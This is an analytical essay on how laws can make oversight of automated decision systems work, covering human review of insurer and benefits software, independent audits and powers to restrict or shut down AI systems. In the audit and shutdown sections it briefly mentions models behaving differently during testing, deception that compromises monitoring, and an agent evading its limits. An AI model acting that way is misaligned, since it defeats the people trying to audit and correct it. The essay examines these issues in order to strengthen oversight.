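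The phrase "other software tool" usefully covers a system like PXDX whether or not it counts as AI. The list of things to consider also gives a regulator something to check, since a doctor who never opened the file cannot have considered the patient's history. But California already required a qualified professional to make these denials before SB 1120, and similar rules did not prevent the practice that ProPublica described. Insurers had no duty to show how their doctors worked, and the new law only partly fills that gap. It sets no caseload limit and doesn't require insurers to report how many claims each doctor decides per hour, so a doctor who opened each file for five seconds would be hard to catch. States also generally cannot apply their insurance laws to health plans that large employers fund themselves.

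One more sentence would have allowed the regulator to calculate the average review time of 1.2 seconds: "Each quarter the insurer shall report, for every reviewer, the number of cases decided, the hours spent on them and the share of cases in which the reviewer opened the medical record." The public learned of the figure only because journalists obtained internal records.

### How well people correct a machine

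In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly cannot, and that their overrides can make results worse or less fair.

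Automation bias can mislead even experienced reviewers, though less than inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

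People can also distrust software and still fail to correct it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran a large experiment for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 528 people to act as applicants, who did timed sums and played a game that involved repaying a loan. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

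Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from the fair software and a third from the generic software. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen had performed well. Those working alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the generic software discriminated against women, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those with the fair software favoured neither gender but still favoured Germans. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair software than the discriminatory generic software.

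These reviewers often overruled the software. Even when it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The software's bias still affected their choices because they did not single out the biased recommendations to overrule. Only a few euros were at stake, and the professionals saw just six facts about each applicant, so a real recruiter with a full file might do better. But a real recruiter also has to satisfy an employer, and in follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

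The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 comparing people, AI and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely results spread. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. This loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as most reviewers do.

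Whether combining people and software improved accuracy depended on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the software with 73%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the software alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, software 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

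Those experiments mostly predate today's AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, so the loss might have been fading. But it reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, up to October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of people alone or AI alone did better, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure is based on only 171 results, and individual experiments varied widely.

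Two findings suggest how to improve review. In the 2026 data, human–AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whereas in ordinary review both do the same part. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 result and found that explanations of the AI's output were associated with better combined performance when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse performance when they did not. This comparison between studies is tentative. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

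Human review may still be useful despite these averages, because most of the experiments measure average performance, whereas reviewers are often there to prevent rare and serious errors. One wrongful refusal of cancer treatment matters more than a few small overpayments. The evidence does count against assuming that adding a person to a process makes it safer.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an insurer's software makes 2,000 decisions a day. If a careful review takes 10 minutes, reviewing every decision takes about 333 hours a day, or 48 people working seven hours each. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each decision, two people are enough. A law that requires only "human review" allows either arrangement, and the second costs about a twenty-fourth as much.

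Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose that 60 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong and that reviewers catch and fix 60% of these, or 36. They also wrongly reverse 2% of the 1,940 correct decisions, creating about 39 new errors. That leaves about 63 wrong decisions (24 missed and 39 introduced), compared with 60 without review. Because correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones, even a low rate of mistaken reversals can offset the errors that reviewers fix. In this example, review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers wrongly reverse less than about 1.9% of correct decisions.

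The total number of errors may not be the right measure. If the 36 corrected errors were refusals of urgent treatment and the 39 new ones are small payments that the insurer did not owe, the review is well worth having. Legislators can act on this judgement by requiring review of refusals only. Reviewers then cannot create new refusals, and they have fewer cases to review.

Directing reviewers to the hard cases can also help. Suppose the software marks the 200 decisions it is least certain about, and these contain 40 of the 60 errors. Five reviewers can spend 10 minutes on each decision. At the same rates, they fix 24 errors and create about three, leaving 39 wrong decisions a day with a tenth of the staff. This works only if the software is less certain about the decisions it gets wrong. The errors that Fang and colleagues found in bleed detection, where five other models gave the same wrong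 answer, would probably not be among the marked cases. Someone should therefore also review a random sample of the unmarked decisions.

### What an override rate can tell a regulator

Companies often report the override rate, the share of the software's decisions that reviewers reverse, because it is easy to collect. In the illustration, reviewers who look at every decision reverse 75 of 2,000, a rate of 3.75%. A team that reversed 75 decisions at random would have the same rate, but would fix only about two errors and create about 73.

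A low override rate can mean either that the software is accurate or that reviewers are not reading the cases. A rate near zero suggests the latter if other evidence, such as successful appeals, shows that the software often errs. Inspectors can also decide where to look by checking for different override rates among reviewers with similar cases, or a sudden fall in the rate after a manager raises the daily quota. A statute should not set a minimum override rate, because reviewers could meet it by reversing a few cases at the end of the day.

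Even a justified override proves little about the other cases. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission web forum, points out that a record of an override rarely shows what the reviewer saw or whether the decision was still reversible then.

### Drafting a review clause

A clause for the insurer could set five things, again with illustrative numbers.

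1. A reviewer decides no more than 42 cases in a seven-hour day and does no other work in those hours.
2. The reviewer sees the full medical file, the software's recommendation, the reasons for it and a list of the kinds of case that the software often gets wrong.
3. The reviewer records a provisional decision before the recommendation appears on the screen.
4. The reviewer may overrule the software without anyone's approval. The insurer asks for the same short explanation whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees, and may not use the number or direction of overrides to set pay or discipline staff.
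5. Every six months an outside examiner measures what share of the software's errors the reviewers catch and what share of its correct decisions they reverse. The insurer publishes both figures. If the review does more harm than good, the insurer must change it or stop using the software for refusals.

A maximum caseload is better than a minimum time per case. If the law requires ten minutes on each case, a reviewer can leave the file open and do something else, and the employer can assign more work to fill that time. With a cap, the employer gains nothing when the reviewer hurries. The right cap differs between dental bills and heart operations, so the regulator should set it in regulations, by timing people as they review cases carefully.

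The provisional decision in paragraph 3 guards against automation bias by making the reviewer form an opinion before seeing the software's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. As a group, these reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence. That supports requiring clinicians to make their own assessment, though not necessarily before seeing the AI's output.

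An independent first judgement uses up most of the time the software was meant to save, so insurers will resist it. A compromise is to require it for a random tenth of cases, which reviewers cannot identify beforehand. The insurer can then compare the reviewers' unaided decisions with those they made after seeing a recommendation. If reviewers agree with the software 80% of the time when unaided and 99% of the time after seeing its recommendation, the recommendation is probably swaying them.

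Paragraph 5 is the most important, because an insurer could follow the first four and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The examiner can use planted errors to measure how many reviewers catch. Reviewers should also learn the outcomes of appeals against their own decisions, since research tentatively suggests that explanations help little without feedback.

### Blame and false reassurance

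Green's main objection to mandatory review is political. If people cannot do the job a policy gives them, the policy makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer every criticism by saying that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame that official.

This happened after an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

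Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the system. This is a sound condition for a government agency, and a legislature can apply a simpler version to private firms by not accepting the presence of a reviewer as a defence. The clause could provide that "the deployer remains liable for a wrong decision whether or not a reviewer approved it".

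One argument for human review is that it has worked in some cases. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information, including what the caller had told them, and this probably matters more than any general human ability to spot a machine's mistakes.

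A person can also learn facts that are not in the database. A benefits officer who telephones a claimant may learn that an employer reported the wrong dates, which no improvement to the software would reveal. Robodebt went wrong after the government removed officers who had made such calls. Someone facing a serious loss also has a reasonable claim to an explanation from a person who can change the decision, even if that person makes slightly more mistakes than the software. Green's evidence is strongest against reviewers who have only the information the software uses. It supports requiring evidence that review works before the law relies on it, but it does not show that the law should abandon review.

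### When a ban or an appeal is better

Human review cannot correct errors that nobody could recognise. The EU's AI Act bans most software that infers employees' emotions at work, which was wiser than requiring a manager to check its output. If the software reports that a worker is resentful, the manager cannot reliably check whether that is true. A ban is the better rule when a wrong output would do serious harm and a competent reviewer with the full file could not tell that it was wrong. If people can make the decision adequately themselves, the law can instead keep the software out of that decision.

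Full automation with a right of appeal is suitable when the software is more accurate than the available reviewers, the person affected can easily recognise an error, and the organisation can undo it cheaply. One example is a toll road where cameras read number plates and software bills the drivers. Someone billed for a road they have never used knows at once that the bill is wrong, and paying a reviewer to look at every photograph would add cost and new mistakes. Software can also approve insurance claims on its own, provided that a person makes any decision to refuse one.

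Appeals correct few errors when few people appeal. According to ProPublica, when Cigna considered adding one test to PXDX, it expected only 5% of patients to appeal a rejection. At that rate, a perfect appeal process would correct three of the 60 daily errors in the illustration, while the mediocre reviewers fixed 36. A statute that allows full automation should therefore make appeals free, suspend payment while they are pending and send them to someone who can change the result by hand. It should also require the organisation to check a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed and, if the sample reveals a faulty method, to correct every decision made with it.

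## Requiring independent audits

The clauses for the benefits agency and the insurer both rely on an outside examiner to test the reviewers and publish the results. That examiner will be of little use if the organisation being examined can choose someone friendly, restrict what they see and keep the report to itself. A law that requires audits therefore has to specify first what the auditor is trying to find out, and then who does the audit, what the auditor may see and what follows from a bad result.

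### Three questions an audit can answer

An auditor can check whether a firm followed its own plan, whether the plan is adequate, or whether the system is safe in use. Suppose a hospital's plan for its bleed detector says that a senior radiologist will re-read ten past scans a month. An auditor checking compliance would count the entries in the log, find 120 for the year and report full compliance. An auditor checking adequacy would calculate that, if the software and the duty radiologist together miss one bleed in every 200 scans, the re-readings will find a missed bleed only about once in 20 months. An auditor checking safety would have independent radiologists re-read several thousand recent scans and count the missed bleeds.

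A law that requires auditors to check only whether firms followed their own plans rewards weak plans, because they are easier to follow. A hospital that promised to re-read 500 scans a month and managed 450 would fail its audit, while one that promised ten and re-read ten would pass.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing frontier AI regulations contain few substantive standards and generally just require companies to have some kind of safety and security policy. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content. An auditor with no other standard to apply can only check whether the company has kept its own commitments.

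Auditors can also reach a correct conclusion about the wrong thing. They might establish that a company's best-known model is well controlled while the company uses a riskier one internally, or test a model with its safety filters on when some customers can switch them off. Brundage and colleagues call these "abstraction errors" and want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. METR, for example, discovered that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover some training runs, which no test of a single model would have revealed.

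### Who selects and pays the auditor

In most industries, the firm under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where in 1996 the High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to commission yearly environmental audits. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose the right to practise. Despite these safeguards, plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements themselves cost.

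*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules. They chose each of these plants' auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly twice the usual price and enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

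The repeat readings showed that audits under the ordinary system were unreliable. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, most of them just below it, but the engineers found 59% of plants above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new rules, false readings of this kind fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where they did not depend on the owner, so the drop was not simply due to better auditors replacing worse ones.

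The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

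The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. Pollution is also easier to recheck than many AI risks, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. A second examiner can similarly recount wrong debts or missed bleeds, but two competent people may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. Independence matters more for such judgements, because they give an auditor who wants to please a client more room to do so.

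A legislature can copy the arrangement by requiring the regulator to keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them to firms at random, pay them from a levy on the firms, and send a second team to repeat a fifth of the work.

### What changed in accounting after Enron

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from consulting and other work for Enron. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, limits the partner in charge of an audit to five years in that role, and requires independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers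 audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them.

Congress did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported this, as Duflo and colleagues note. The European Union adopted such a requirement in 2014, usually applying after ten years with the same firm. The Gujarat scheme gives reason to doubt that rotation alone achieves much. Plants had to change auditors every three years, but each new auditor still needed the plant's business.

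Inspecting the auditors seems more valuable. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that 46% of the audits it examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. It deliberately picks many risky audits, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct, but without inspections investors would not know that the evidence was lacking. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with a significant number of board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Sarbanes-Oxley reduced the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment tried to remove, but did not eliminate it, because American companies still pay their own auditors.

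### What the auditor may see

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion in its accounts turned out not to exist. Its auditor reportedly went years without asking the bank directly whether it held the money. An AI auditor who accepts a developer's written statements without checking them could also miss false claims, and many assessments of frontier models still depend heavily on such statements.

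Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much an auditor saw and therefore how much to trust the auditor's conclusion. They describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor can use | Time and cost | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
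| 2. Moderate | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; incident records; interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| 3. High | All models, relevant records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
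| 4. Very high | Records that reveal tampering; unannounced inspections of data centres; several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A limited audit could support the statement that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, but not the statement that the company is safe. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. They recommend limited assurance as the minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected moderate audits to become practical by mid-year, given some investment, and considered high and very high assurance not yet feasible.

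If a statute requires an "independent audit" without specifying a level, companies can buy the cheapest one. The statute can either adopt a scale like this one or list what the auditor is entitled to, such as logs, past versions, incident records and private interviews with staff. Accountants who cannot get the evidence they need must say so in their opinion, and may have to decline to give one. The statute should likewise require AI auditors to report every refusal to provide evidence, and regulators to treat an unjustified refusal as a failed audit.

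### Local Law 144 and the missing standard

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

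The auditor calculates how often the software favours applicants of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so under that law an employer whose software scored 0.3 could publish the figure and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws would still apply. Illinois took a different approach in amendments that took effect in January 2026. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that these prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice.

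The larger weakness was that, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's rules define this to mean that the employer relies only on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that claims to give slightly more weight to interviews therefore needs no audit, even if another employer needs one for identical software.

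For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software was exempt, or might have done an audit and hidden the result. The researchers called this "null compliance". Employers also had a reason not to publish a report, since it could help someone sue them for discrimination.

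Self-selection may also explain why almost all the ratios in those reports were above 0.8, since employers with worse figures could decide that the law did not apply to them. But in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set, all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

Many of these audits revealed little about the employers that published them. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group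 was being compared, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, but a milder one still gave 28%. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement did not make up for these gaps. The city department relied on complaints, but job seekers rarely know what software has ranked them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the department. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.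 The department had not consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

A better law would cover any software that scores, ranks or filters applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. It would also require every employer above a certain size to file a yearly list of its hiring software, or a signed statement that it has none. An inspector could then treat a missing audit as a breach without first proving how managers make decisions. Employers usually lease the software from a vendor that holds the data an auditor needs, so the law should require the vendor to supply it. New York City regulates employers but has little power over vendors based elsewhere. A state or national legislature could more easily impose that requirement.

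### Who gets the report, and what happens next

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) handles some of these points better. It requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services, so a platform cannot exempt itself. Platforms must give the auditor access to data and premises, and the auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has one month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential passages, but regulators get the full text. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

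The DSA still lets platforms choose and pay their auditors, though it limits the other services an auditor may sell them and requires them to change auditors after ten years. Some of its standards are also loose. Platforms must reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to elections or children, with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Without a more precise standard, an auditor may find it much easier to confirm that a platform followed its procedures than to decide that the procedures are too weak.

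| | Gujarat experiment | Local Law 144 | US company accounts | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Researchers, at random | Employer | Independent directors | Platform |
| Who pays | Central fund | Employer | Company | Platform |
| Standard | Numerical pollution limits | None for the result | Detailed accounting rules | Legal duties, some very broad |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | Nobody routinely | PCAOB | No dedicated inspector |
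| After a bad finding | Regulator can fine or close the plant | The law requires nothing | Company corrects its accounts; regulator may act | Platform must respond within a month; Commission may fine |

A company will usually see a draft of the audit report before anyone else. This lets it correct the auditor's factual mistakes, but it can also press for softer conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest putting the company's objections on record. A simpler safeguard is to have the auditor send the draft to the regulator and the company on the same day, so that the regulator can see what changed. If the auditor finds an immediate danger, they should tell the regulator at once.

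A government website should publish at least a summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions, along with the company's response. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours locating and processing the New York audits, and found that some employers or auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers recommend a central collection, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old reports.

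An audit can also become outdated within days if the developer changes the model or removes a filter. The audit report should therefore list the conditions its findings depend on, and the developer should have to notify the regulator when one of them changes. The regulator can then decide whether to order a new audit or only a check of the part that changed.

The Gujarat plants had good reason to take honest reports seriously, because the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of them at least once in the year before the experiment. A clause for hospital software might give the hospital 30 days to correct a fault, after which it must stop the affected use until an auditor confirms the repair. If the fault puts patients in immediate danger, the hospital should stop that use at once.

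### The shortage of auditors

Few people can audit a frontier developer, and many of those who can have worked for one or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would let a recent employee of the company work on a narrow technical part of the audit but not lead the audit. They also suggest training academic researchers, who often have the technical skills, and having large accounting firms work with small specialist groups under one lead auditor who is responsible for the whole report.

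Independence rules borrowed from accounting may be hard for auditors of frontier AI developers to meet. Accountants often treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its revenue. An audit firm that splits its work equally needs seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. The limit would matter much less if a central fund paid auditors and the regulator assigned their work, because no developer could take its business elsewhere.

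The shortage of qualified auditors is also a reason to phase in the duty. If a legislature requires more audits than qualified people can do, unqualified people will do them. Bills in the US Congress would have the government license private verifiers. Licensing could set a minimum standard but would not by itself create more experts. A law could begin with the few developers whose models could do the most harm and extend the duty to others as the regulator approves more auditors.

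### Trade secrets, cost and immature methods

Developers object, with reason, that auditors could leak valuable secrets. A stolen model works without its developer's safeguards, and one auditor may work for several competitors. But companies already show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers. An auditor can work on the company's premises, use its monitored computers and take nothing away. Software can also let an auditor test a model without copying it, while hiding the tests from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The remaining risk justifies limiting who sees the most sensitive material and punishing leaks, but not letting the developer decide what the auditor may examine.

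Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. Suppose a regulator assigns moderate audits to ten of them at $1 million each and pays for a second team to repeat two. This would cost $12 million a year, or $1.2 million per developer, which is little for companies that spend billions on computing. A hospital could not afford a similar audit for one bleed detector, but if 200 hospitals use the same product, one $400,000 audit of the developer would cost each of them $2,000. Each hospital would still need a cheaper check on its own scans, or the audit would have the same defect as the pooled data in New York.

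The hardest objection to answer is that nobody yet knows how to do some auditing work well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. A model may also behave differently during testing. Brundage and colleagues accept that there are no agreed and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier audits. They propose setting the goals of an audit in lasting rules and letting the methods change quickly.

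Much of an audit does not depend on new methods. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether logs are complete, whether anyone overruled the safety staff, and how many errors, such as wrong debts or missed bleeds, a sample of cases contains. A regulator can test the reliability of the less settled parts by giving two teams the same evidence and comparing their conclusions. If the teams often disagree about whether a model is dangerous, a favourable report from one of them is weak evidence that the model is safe. Until such comparisons give consistent results, a statute should not let a company use a clean audit as a defence when its system causes harm.

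## Giving someone the power to stop or correct an AI system

An audit that finds a dangerous fault protects people only if someone then restricts the system or switches it off. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but doesn't specify who may use it or when. Stopping the system completely is also often unnecessary. A statute should therefore provide several interventions and specify, for each one, who may use it, what trigger and evidence justify it, how fast it takes effect, how long it lasts, how the company can appeal, and what safe state the system goes into.

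### From correction to shutdown

An official whose only power is to shut a system down will seldom use it. Switching off a widely used system hurts the people who rely on it, and they will blame the official if the danger turns out to be small. A cautious official waits until the evidence is overwhelming, and by then the harm may have happened. Companies know this, so they have little reason to fear the power. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, makes this argument about regulators in general and recommends a range of sanctions that starts with mild ones.

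The table applies the six points to an AI agent that pays bills for a bank's customers. One developer supplies the agent to many banks. The figures are illustrative.

| Intervention | Who may order it, and on what trigger and evidence | How fast, and for how long | Appeal | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: reverse one payment | Any complaints officer, if the customer's instructions show that the payment was wrong | Same day; permanent | The recipient may complain to an ombudsman | The money is back in the customer's account |
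| Restrict: no payments to new recipients | The bank's duty officer, after three confirmed wrong payments in a day | 15 minutes; up to 30 days | The developer may ask the bank's risk committee | Regular bills go out as usual |
| Slow: limit payments per minute | The payment software, automatically, at twice the usual rate | At once; until a person has checked | None needed | Payments wait in a queue, and staff release urgent ones |
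| Pause: no payments by the agent | The duty officer or the regulator, if logs show the agent exceeding its permissions | Five minutes; up to 72 hours | The regulator reviews the pause within a day | Staff and older software pay the bills that are due |
| Withdraw: remove this version from every bank | The regulator, if logs from two banks show the same serious fault | 24 hours; until tests confirm the repair | A court hears the developer within seven days | Banks return to the previous version |
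| Shut down: stop every copy, including the developer's own | The head of the regulator, on evidence that the agent is evading its limits | One hour; 14 days unless a court extends it | A court hears the developer within three days | The developer preserves the model and its logs; banks use their older software |

The mild powers should go to people who work closely with customers, because they see mistakes early and can do little damage if they overreact. Using the severe powers should require stronger evidence and come with a quicker appeal. Whoever holds the severe powers should be free to skip the milder steps, because an agent that is emptying accounts has to be paused immediately.

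### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake, and the firm lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described the errors in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

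Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded so far and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the share counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

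In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders long after customers had received their shares.

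In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. Correcting the trades afterwards was mostly impossible, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks.

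Rule 15c3-5, which was meant to prevent this, had been in force for a year. It requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to stop orders from reaching the market if they are mistaken, duplicated or above a preset capital limit. The firm must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight had written procedures, periodic reviews and a signed certificate, but the table shows that these contributed little to detecting, judging, acting and verifying.

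| Step | What Knight had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 97 automatic e-mails before the market opened, all pointing to Power Peg; a screen that showed the unwanted shares piling up | Anyone with the job of reading the e-mails; an alarm on the screen |
| Judge | A $2 million limit on the account where the shares collected | The limit on the screen, so that staff could see the breach; a quick way to tell where the shares came from |
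| Act | Automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group | Automatic shutdown for the router; instructions on when to disconnect it |
| Verify | Reviews and a certificate | A check on whether the controls could stop a faulty router |

Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault almost immediately. Instead, staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

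The reviews had missed the danger because they largely confirmed that Knight's existing controls worked, without checking for missing ones. Knight had a chance to notice the danger in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It repaired that system but did not check whether others could also send mistaken orders. The certificate was also defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls did comply, and the chief executive did not notice.

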